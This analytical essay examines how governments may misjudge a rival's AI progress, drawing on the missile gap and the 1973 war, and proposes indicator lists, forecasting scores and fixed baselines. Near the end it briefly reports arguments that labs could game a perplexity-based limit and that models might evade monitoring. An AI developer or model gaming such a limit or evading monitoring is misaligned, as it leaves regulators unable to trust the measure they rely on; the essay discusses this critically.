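Gradual gains are compatible with a decisive level of capability if steady improvement has sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with military planning. A planner's horizon is the number of successive decisions over which it can reliably work out the consequences. Some plans are traps that look attractive at first and turn bad only several decisions later.

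Suppose that moving an army's supplies to a new port looks sensible for eight decisions but strands them at the ninth. A planner that looks seven or eight decisions ahead will fall into the trap. One that looks nine ahead will avoid it, and can set the same trap for an enemy with a shorter horizon. Going from eight to nine is no bigger an increase than going from seven to eight, but it has a much larger effect.

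An advantage in planning could win battles without overriding a rival's deterrence, but an advantage in undersea sensing could threaten the deterrence itself. Several countries rely on nuclear-armed submarines because an enemy that can't find them can't destroy them in a first strike. Pruet and colleagues imagine that by 2030 AI has made progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. The decade to 2040 would then bring a century of progress. Before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines had been deployed, the science of finding them would be 50 years ahead of where it was expected to be when they retired.

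This is a thought experiment, and Pruet and colleagues don't predict it will happen. They list "capability thresholds that flip deterrence dynamics" among the things researchers should examine, and write that systematic research on how much AI speeds up science is still scarce. OpenAI also benefits commercially when governments regard AI as vital to national power.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they think the speed at which it transforms society will be limited more by how fast people and organizations change than by how fast its capabilities improve. In medicine, for instance, AI may well find promising drugs sooner, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers changed how they work.

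Their essay is about society in general, but the same reasoning applies to submarines. A navy with a brilliant design for a sensor would still have to build it, place it across an ocean, test it against real submarines and connect it to weapons. Its commanders would have to trust the sensor enough to risk a nuclear war. Some of the people OpenAI interviewed make a similar point. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, said that AI's military effect depends mainly on how well armed forces assimilate it, and compared a military that can't assimilate it to a person at a feast who can't open their mouth.

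The two papers disagree least about hacking. Kapoor and colleagues accept that AI has progressed rapidly on tasks where success is easy to verify, and it is easy to tell whether an attack on a computer worked. Attackers also don't need new factories or fleets. Pruet and colleagues also single out cybersecurity as an area where AI may have extraordinary abilities while remaining ordinary elsewhere. But a state that lost many of its computer networks could still have nuclear weapons, so hacking might do enormous damage without being decisive.

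This is a problem for the whole argument. The abilities that can spread fastest are not obviously decisive, while an ability such as finding submarines might be decisive but would take years to build and test. A rival's intelligence services could watch much of that work, even if they had dismissed every benchmark score. Codebreaking may be an exception, because a state whose AI found a way to break an enemy's codes would need little new equipment and would have strong reasons to keep the discovery secret. British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects much of the internet, and kept it secret for years.

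The American lead is another problem for the argument. If the United States is months ahead of China, it should reach any dangerous level first and learn from its own models what that level makes possible. To surprise the United States, China would have to overtake it, hide a better model, or put a weaker model to better use.

Kapoor and colleagues' emphasis on organizations makes the last of these more likely. One respondent to the IST survey thought that the military with the "highest learning rate" would do better than others "even if the AI itself is slightly worse". An official who accepts that adoption sets the pace therefore has reason to worry less about when a rival will release its next model and more about how the rival's armed forces are using the current one. Benchmarks and lags would not measure that kind of progress.

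### How long a discount has to last

The sixth premise asks for more than a strategic surprise requires. A state doesn't have to ignore a rival until the rival's capability is decisive. It only has to recognize the danger too late to finish its response:

time of recognition + time needed to respond > time when the capability becomes decisive

If new defences take two years to build, recognizing the threat 18 months ahead is six months too late. Pruet and colleagues note that military planning and procurement run on long cycles, and that whether much more capable AI is two or ten years away makes little difference to institutions that take even longer to change. In the IST survey, 59% of respondents named the speed of response among the most significant gaps in defending against AI threats.

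Exponential growth makes this worse. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival's models become dangerous at some time horizon and that their horizon doubles every 3.6 months. A state that needs a year to respond has to start when the horizon is a tenth of the dangerous level, and a state that needs two years has to start at about a hundredth. An analyst could correctly say at that point that the rival's models are nowhere near dangerous, but the state would still be late if it waited.

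People do come to discount AI progress less, though. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the nine months before a survey in April and May 2026. The 2026 American threat assessment also gave AI much more space than earlier editions. These changes may still be too slow. At the pace METR reports, AI time horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months, so a forecaster can raise an estimate substantially and still fall further behind.

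### The missile gap

The best-known American error about a rival's technology was an overestimate. In the late 1950s American intelligence concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. Politicians called the difference the "missile gap".

In late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. By early 1960 the CIA expected 36 by the end of the year, but the Soviets had deployed two. The United States had been slightly ahead, since its first ICBM became operational in September 1959 and the first Soviet one went on combat duty in January 1960.

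The forecasts for the following year were no better. A *National Intelligence Estimate* published by the State Department gives a range of 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The agencies disagreed about where in that range the number would fall, but they all thought that more than 200 was unlikely, and they all assumed that the Soviets were building missiles quickly.

A later CIA talking paper, *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"*, says that the agencies "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects and didn't correct the error until 1961. It blames the crisis on how the surge in Soviet missile tests and space flights shocked intelligence officers, politicians and the public in 1957. People also compared what the Soviets might build with what the United States had planned, which made the gap look real.

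Intelligence officers also had a professional reason to err towards overestimating a rival. The CIA's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* explains that they tended to hedge towards the most plausible worst case because underestimating the most threatening case "could bring disaster and defeat". This is direct evidence against the idea that analysts naturally play down a rival. An analyst who shares the public's wish to think machines unimpressive may still fear missing the next Sputnik.

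British analysts worked from much the same raw intelligence and estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately, although they did poorly on shorter-range missiles. The American figures therefore didn't follow from the evidence alone, but depended heavily on assumptions about what the Soviets would do with their technology. The same gap between ability and deployment separates a high benchmark score from an AI system an army can use.

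According to the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?*, aerial and satellite photography eventually gave the agency a more accurate picture of Soviet missile forces, which settled the matter and let policymakers change course. Analysts of AI have one advantage, because they can download China's open-weight models and test them directly. But photographs can't show what an unreleased model can do, so analysts could overestimate or underestimate secret systems for longer than the missile gap lasted.

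The missile gap shows that a security bureaucracy can overestimate a rival for years, so the claim that officials will keep discounting a rival until the end needs evidence specific to AI. One case can't show whether overestimating a rival is more common than underestimating one.

### How a discount could end in alarm

Underestimating and overestimating a rival can also be two stages of the same mistake. Suppose an analyst accepts a rival's abilities as of a certain date and explains away every later result. After 18 months at the pace METR measured, the rival's time horizon will be 32 times the figure the analyst accepted.

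Then the analyst sees something they can't explain away, such as a successful attack on a power company, and has to add all the missed growth to the estimate at once. The rival may have improved by the usual 21% that month, but its estimated capability rises 32-fold. Someone who mistook this jump for the rival's real rate of improvement would forecast far too much progress.

The analyst will also have lost confidence in the excuses for discounting the rival's progress. Some were probably right, since a few of the rival's scores really were inflated. But after the shock, nobody will have much patience for sorting the good excuses from the bad, and a worst-case estimate will seem prudent. That reaction would resemble the one in the United States after 1957, although Eisenhower's response to Sputnik suggests that such a shock can happen even if officials haven't long discounted a rival's progress.

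A sudden alarm matters most if it makes a government consider a preventive attack to stop a rival from gaining an advantage later. Pruet and colleagues describe two states, one ahead in AI and one permanently behind. The state behind can wait or try to cripple the leader's AI programme. If AI brings its benefits gradually, waiting is better, because an attack would do the state more harm than it prevents. If AI could quickly give the leader a decisive advantage, the state behind has a much stronger reason to attack first.

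A simplified version of the calculation shows how beliefs alone could change the decision. An attack looks worthwhile when:

p × s × L > C

Here p is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain a decisive capability, s is the chance that an attack would stop it, L is the loss if the rival succeeds, and C is the cost of attacking. Suppose that L is 100, C is 20 and s is one half. A government that puts p at 10% sees an expected benefit of 5 and waits. If an alarming incident raises p to 60%, the expected benefit becomes 30 and an attack looks worthwhile, even though the rival's programme may have barely changed since the week before.

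Pruet and colleagues observe that a state is less likely to strike first when it believes it has time to respond. A government that has long discounted a rival's progress believes this for the wrong reason, and loses time it could have used to strengthen its defences or negotiate. When it stops discounting that progress, it has less time, fewer options and less faith in its own analysts. If it then overestimates the rival, as American agencies did after 1957, it might attack to prevent a capability that the rival was nowhere near having.

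The state with the strongest motive would be the one that thought it was behind. Current estimates put China behind, so the danger could come from Chinese officials who had long dismissed American progress as hype and suddenly became alarmed, as well as from Americans who underrate Chinese models. The United States would face the same temptation if it suddenly concluded that it had fallen behind.

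### How well each premise holds up

The claim that a rival's gains arrive in steps is well supported, as long as it allows for short-lived alarms such as those over R1 and K3. There is also good evidence that skilled forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI, but not that the AI effect was the reason.

Governments plausibly need indicators named in advance, because so much AI progress happens out of sight, but they also have other sources of warning. It is also plausible that people, including analysts and policymakers, explain indicators away. The evidence that officials do this consists mostly of insiders' complaints about their colleagues, and officials also have incentives to assume the worst, which make them less likely to dismiss an indicator.

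The claim that AI will reach a decisive level is conjecture. AI's hacking ability is advancing quickly but may not be decisive, and nobody has shown that AI can make submarines easy to find. The claim that officials would discount a rival's AI until then is also conjecture, and the missile gap is evidence against it. It is more plausible that they would discount it for a shorter time, but this could be just as harmful, because a state that needs two years to respond will be too late if it recognizes the threat with one year left.

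## Ways to hold a standard fixed

A government that needs two years to respond to a threat gains time by deciding early what it will accept as a warning. Some remedies work against moved goalposts and others against normalization, so no single one covers every habit that delays recognition.

### Lists of indicators

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, CIA analysts knew that both countries were mobilizing, but thought they were training or preparing to defend against an Israeli attack. A decade later, the supervisor of the Arab-Israeli military analysts explained that they had decided not to panic until they saw X. When X happened, they waited for Y. When they saw Y, they didn't want to get ahead of the Israelis until they saw Z, and by the time they saw Z, the war was under way (quoted in an article by Jack Davis, reprinted in Bruce 2016, *Analyst, Thought Leader, Teacher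 Extraordinaire*).

These were professional analysts moving the goalposts on a rival, the behaviour that the argument about strategic surprise depends on. But the account comes from one supervisor's memory, and it concerns troops, which are easier to recognize as a threat than a benchmark score. Jack Davis himself warns that anecdotes can't replace systematic surveys.

Indicator lists are supposed to prevent this. Analysts list the events they would expect to see if a development they consider unlikely were coming. They check the list at fixed intervals and agree how many of the events would change their judgment. Jack Davis thinks even a high-confidence judgment should come with such a list, and that managers should ask analysts what new evidence would make them change their key assumptions. The 1973 analysts had picked out X, but nothing obliged them to act when it happened.

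A list can also contain the wrong events. The CIA's analysts assumed that Egypt wouldn't attack until it had rebuilt its air force, which Israel had nearly destroyed in 1967. President Anwar Sadat planned to use Soviet surface-to-air missiles instead, and his government encouraged the belief that it needed new aircraft first. An analyst who waited for the aircraft would have been surprised by the 1973 war even without changing the standard.

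Something similar could happen with AI if an indicator named a means, such as a certain number of advanced chips, and the rival managed with fewer. Naming an effect, such as breaking into a defended network, is safer, but a rival that knew the indicator could still keep the relevant model secret.

### Written criteria, a judge and a date

Forecasting contests add a deadline and someone other than the forecaster to decide what happened, both of which the 1973 analysts lacked. The forecast "China will soon have dangerous hacking AI" can never clearly turn out false, unlike "By December 31, 2027, the government's testing centre will report that a Chinese model has passed this test."

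Dated questions also let people score forecasters. A common method is the Brier score:

score = (forecast probability − outcome)²

A forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If a rival's model passes the test, an analyst who put the chance at 10% scores 0.81 and one who put it at 60% scores 0.16. One bad score may be bad luck, but a bad average over fifty questions is hard to attribute to luck.

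Some evidence suggests that such feedback helps. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) notes that meteorologists, expert bridge players and professional horse-race handicappers all get plenty of good feedback on their judgments and are well calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches how often they are right. Parts of the Canadian intelligence community also began giving analysts feedback, and the defence researcher David Mandel told the council's committee that simple training had significantly improved their performance.

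A standard can't be held fixed if its wording is vague. OpenAI and Microsoft's contract, for example, named a panel to verify AGI but gave it no test to apply. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that AI models mostly drafted under human direction, recommends concrete triggers for reassessing plans. These include AI that can complete multiweek software projects by itself and AI that does more than half of AI research.

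These triggers are much better than "AGI", but a judge would still need to know how many projects, how often the AI must succeed, and who measures its share of the research. They also call only for planners to revise their assumptions, and officials can put that off without anyone noticing.

The judge may also be unable to show the evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Outsiders can therefore read the verdict but have little evidence to check it against. A rival state's companies would probably allow less access than Anthropic did.

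### A worked indicator

Suppose a government worries that a rival's AI might attack its companies and public services. The invented details below show how an indicator could rule out the most likely excuses.

| Part | Wording | Excuse it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A model released by a company in the rival state can take over a defended company network without human help | "That isn't real intelligence" |
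| Test | Ten attempts on each of ten private simulated networks with automated defences | "It had seen the answers" |
| Threshold | At least one complete takeover on five of the ten networks | "It usually fails" |
| Valid pass | Nobody helps after the attack starts, each attempt costs under $1,000, and the attack uses only software that the public can get | "Nobody could do this in practice" |
| Judge and date | The state's testing centre and one outside evaluator report within 30 days of each major release, until December 31, 2027 | "We need to study it longer" |
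| Response | Within 60 days, hospitals, power companies and water utilities must cut their control systems off from the internet, with money that the legislature has already approved | "It's serious, but we should wait" |

The threshold counts a network as lost after one success because real attackers can try again. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − p)^10. Kimi K3 finished the British and American testers' simulated attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker with ten tries would succeed about 65% of the time, though K3 might do much worse against the automated defences in this test.

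The indicator should also list objections that don't count. The government could agree in advance that a pass stands even if the model learned by copying American models or American models score higher, since neither fact makes hospitals safer. Anyone who thinks a pass is invalid would have two weeks to name the condition the testers broke. The testers would then build new networks and run the test again, and the second result would be final.

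If people later find that the test was a poor proxy, they should be able to replace it, but only for future models. The new version should predict something that could turn out false, as Lakatos's rule requires. The old result and the promised response would stand.

The response is defensive and fairly cheap because the test will sometimes give a false alarm. If a pass triggered sanctions or an attack, officials would have a strong reason to dispute every pass, and a mistaken one could start a conflict. The promised response is also the weakest part of the design, since a legislature can always cancel it. A government could at least require any official who declines to act to sign a written explanation, so that inaction would no longer be the easiest choice.

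### Old baselines

Written indicators do little to counter normalization. To restore a sense of the total change, analysts could compare a rival's newest model with a reference model from several years ago, as well as with the last report. They would keep a working copy of the reference model and run it and the newest model on the same tasks. Open-weight models suit this well because nobody can withdraw a downloaded copy.

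The main difficulty is that old tests become less useful for measuring progress as scores approach the maximum. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on dozens of academic subjects, appeared in 2020. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% by 2023 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Errors in about 6.5% of the questions make it impossible to score much above 93% without cheating, so this small gain closed more than half of the remaining gap, from 6.6 points to 2.8. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

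Analysts can avoid this problem by linking old tests to new ones through models tested on both, as CAISI does. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts models from different years on a single scale and finds that the best ones improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At that rate, a new leading model would typically be about 1.8 units ahead of the leading model from three years earlier.

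A distant baseline can also make a danger seem closer than it is. Any exponential trend looks enormous over several years, so an official who hears "two hundred times better than in 2023" may conclude that the danger is imminent, or may get used to that phrase too. The comparison shows how fast a rival has improved, but not how close it is to a dangerous level.

The same long view can help analysts judge their own excuses. The National Research Council recommends an "outside view", which means setting aside the details of a case and looking at how similar cases turned out. An analyst who thinks a rival's benchmark score won't carry over to real work could look up the last twenty times colleagues made that claim and count how many were still right a year later.

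### Analysts who are new to the subject

Heuer suspected that people who come to a subject late may see what its specialists miss. Jack Davis calls this the "paradox of expertise", because experts have more to unlearn before they can accept that something exceptional is happening. After the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, a senior analyst who had got it wrong said there had been a "nearly perfect correlation" between analysts' depth of expertise and how long they took to see what was happening.

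A manager could give the raw evidence to an analyst from another field who hasn't yet read the current assessment. The analyst would write a judgment, and the specialists would then have to explain in writing where they disagreed and why.

Bringing in fresh eyes can fail if the newcomer defers to the specialists, as happened before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. In two successive weeks, the chairman of the intelligence community's Warning Committee was worried enough to consider raising the alarm. Both times he called in the CIA's Middle East experts and accepted their view that war was unlikely, because he had only recently begun to read about the region in detail.

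Editing can have the same effect. Months before the Berlin Wall fell, a CIA analyst drafted a paper arguing that the obstacles to German reunification were no longer strong enough to keep the issue from being considered. Colleagues each asked for small changes, and a senior reviewer then removed nearly all of the argument from the paper's main conclusions. A newcomer's judgment would therefore have to reach officials unedited, alongside the specialists' reply.

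Officials usually shouldn't prefer the newcomer. Most of the time events continue on their current course, and experts' habits of mind quickly produce satisfactory judgments. Jack Davis repeats a view common at the CIA that "an open mind is as dysfunctional as an empty mind." A newcomer to AI could easily accept an inflated benchmark score that a specialist in Chinese models would not take at face value.

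### Measures with a real scale

A pass-or-fail test makes it easy to move the goalposts, because once a machine passes, discussion turns to a different test. Burden (2024) gives the example of mazes in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*. If a system solves 80% of a set of mazes, we can't tell whether it is good at mazes without knowing how hard they were. If evaluators instead report the largest maze it can reliably solve, the result doesn't depend on which mazes they chose. METR's time horizon is a measure of this kind, and analysts can track it for years without starting over.

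The scale only helps if its units mean something. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum about the vertical axis of AI charts, argues that benchmark scores can rank models but can't measure the distance between them. For some tasks, such as making scientific breakthroughs, any success could be transformative, while a higher success rate could add little by comparison. A threshold must therefore be based on what the ability would let someone do, not on a round number on the scale.

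### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 AI companies began to argue about whether to fix limits on their own systems in this way. On November 22, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI proposed that developers compare their models, and inform shared safety standards, with a measure called perplexity (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, made the case). It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the stage in which it learns from a very large body of data:

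perplexity = e^L, where L = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first word that actually appeared, and so on for N words. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.) Researchers call L the loss, and lower is better. If a model gives four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, then L is about 1.04 and the perplexity is about 2.8. This means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely words each time.

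OpenAI's figures put the loss of GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 (listed in overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). A model at about 0.76 started to produce groundbreaking mathematics. Lorica grants that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026).

On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't.

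Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called loss an excellent research tool but named three drawbacks to using it as a limit. The most important is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and gets feedback. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, gives the figures that Kaplan used, which combine OpenAI's losses with capability scores from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index:

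| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would react. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan thinks that a company could, at almost no cost, change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong. If a limit covered only pretraining, companies would do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that depart from what people intend.

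The objection about reinforcement learning is the strongest because it rests on OpenAI's own results. No laboratory has yet faced a limit, so the risk that one would game it is a prediction, though a plausible one. In an extreme example from Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite perplexity but could be arbitrarily capable.

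Ivanov also used 19 open-weight reasoning models to estimate how much a cap would slow progress. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year, whereas the best open-weight scores rose by 13.3. Progress at fixed perplexity was therefore about 52% as fast (range 35% to 75%), so a cap would at most roughly halve the pace. Ivanov doubts that this necessarily holds for the leading closed models. The estimate also comes from a period without any cap, and companies that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

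A measure that is held fixed can miss progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. Yet capabilities grew faster over much of that period. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models and reinforcement learning became important. An official who chose perplexity as the measure in 2023 and stuck to it would have reported that OpenAI had made little progress.

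Mowshowitz adds that perplexity scores depend on the data and on how a model splits text into fragments, which makes it hard to compare companies. Comparison would be even harder with a rival state, whose companies could report whatever figure they liked. Testers can measure an open-weight model's perplexity themselves if the company releases the version from before reinforcement learning.

Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss and other measurements, so the two chief scientists disagree less than the headlines made it seem. Kaplan wants to add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Using several measures reduces the chance that something goes undetected, but it also lets people cite whichever one hasn't moved, so the standard has to include the rule for combining them.

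Suppose there are four independent measures. If any one can trigger a response, and each has a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9^4, or about 34%. If a response requires all four, and each has an 80% chance of detecting a real danger, they will all detect it only about 41% of the time. Neither rule is obviously right, but choosing one after seeing the results would not hold the standard fixed.

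### Thresholds and sudden jumps

Even a well-chosen threshold can fail if a model's abilities jump past it. Anthropic uses two thresholds for the risk that its models could help people make chemical or biological weapons, a lower one for known kinds of weapon and a higher one for novel kinds. In November 2026 the company judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Mowshowitz agreed in another post, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would detect a step change in advance.

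The doubt is reasonable, because evaluators can test a model only once it exists. Testing is harder in biology, where evaluators can't have someone build a new weapon to see whether the model helps, so they must rely on proxy tests. METR also reports that capabilities are getting harder to measure, so a jump might not be obvious even after the model exists.

A safety margin is the usual answer. It has to allow for a sudden jump as well as for steady growth while the state responds:

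alarm level = dangerous level ÷ (growth during the response × largest jump between tests)

If a response takes six months and the ability doubles every 3.6 months, the ability grows about 3.2-fold during the response. If one model could also be four times better than the last, the alarm should go off at about a thirteenth of the dangerous level. This protects only against jumps of up to fourfold. An alarm set that low will look premature to most people when it goes off, so officials will be tempted to explain it away.

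### Whether structured techniques make analysts more accurate

Intelligence agencies use the term "structured analytic techniques" for methods such as indicator lists and devil's advocacy. Another, the analysis of competing hypotheses, requires analysts to write out several explanations and compare the evidence against each. The CIA has promoted these methods for years. Jack Davis, who came to support them after about 20 years as an analyst, believed they might have prevented some of the agency's well-known failures.

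That is an experienced person's opinion about cases that had already gone wrong, and evidence that the techniques improve accuracy is weak. The National Research Council's chapter on learning and evaluation describes the intelligence agencies' use of them but cites no trial in which analysts who used them made better judgments than analysts who didn't. The Council also warns that intuition is a poor guide to whether a method works. Doctors routinely used right-heart catheterization to monitor very ill patients until a rigorous study linked it to higher death rates.

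Jack Davis concedes that analysts who go through a challenge exercise, such as devil's advocacy, usually keep their original judgment. They may have been right, or they may have treated the exercise as a formality. We can't tell which without comparing their judgments with what happened.

Some simpler practices have better support. The National Research Council cites feedback, as well as an experiment in which doctors had to list reasons why each of several diagnoses might have been correct. Listing reasons reduced hindsight bias, the tendency to think afterwards that one would have known the answer. Research also generally favours the outside view, which bases predictions on how similar cases turned out, over predictions based on a case's details. None of this work tested judgments about a rival's AI.

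A government could run that test itself by randomly assigning some analysts to use written indicators and old baselines while others worked as usual, and asking both groups for dated forecasts about the next Chinese models. Because AI is developing so quickly, the first forecasts would be scored within months.
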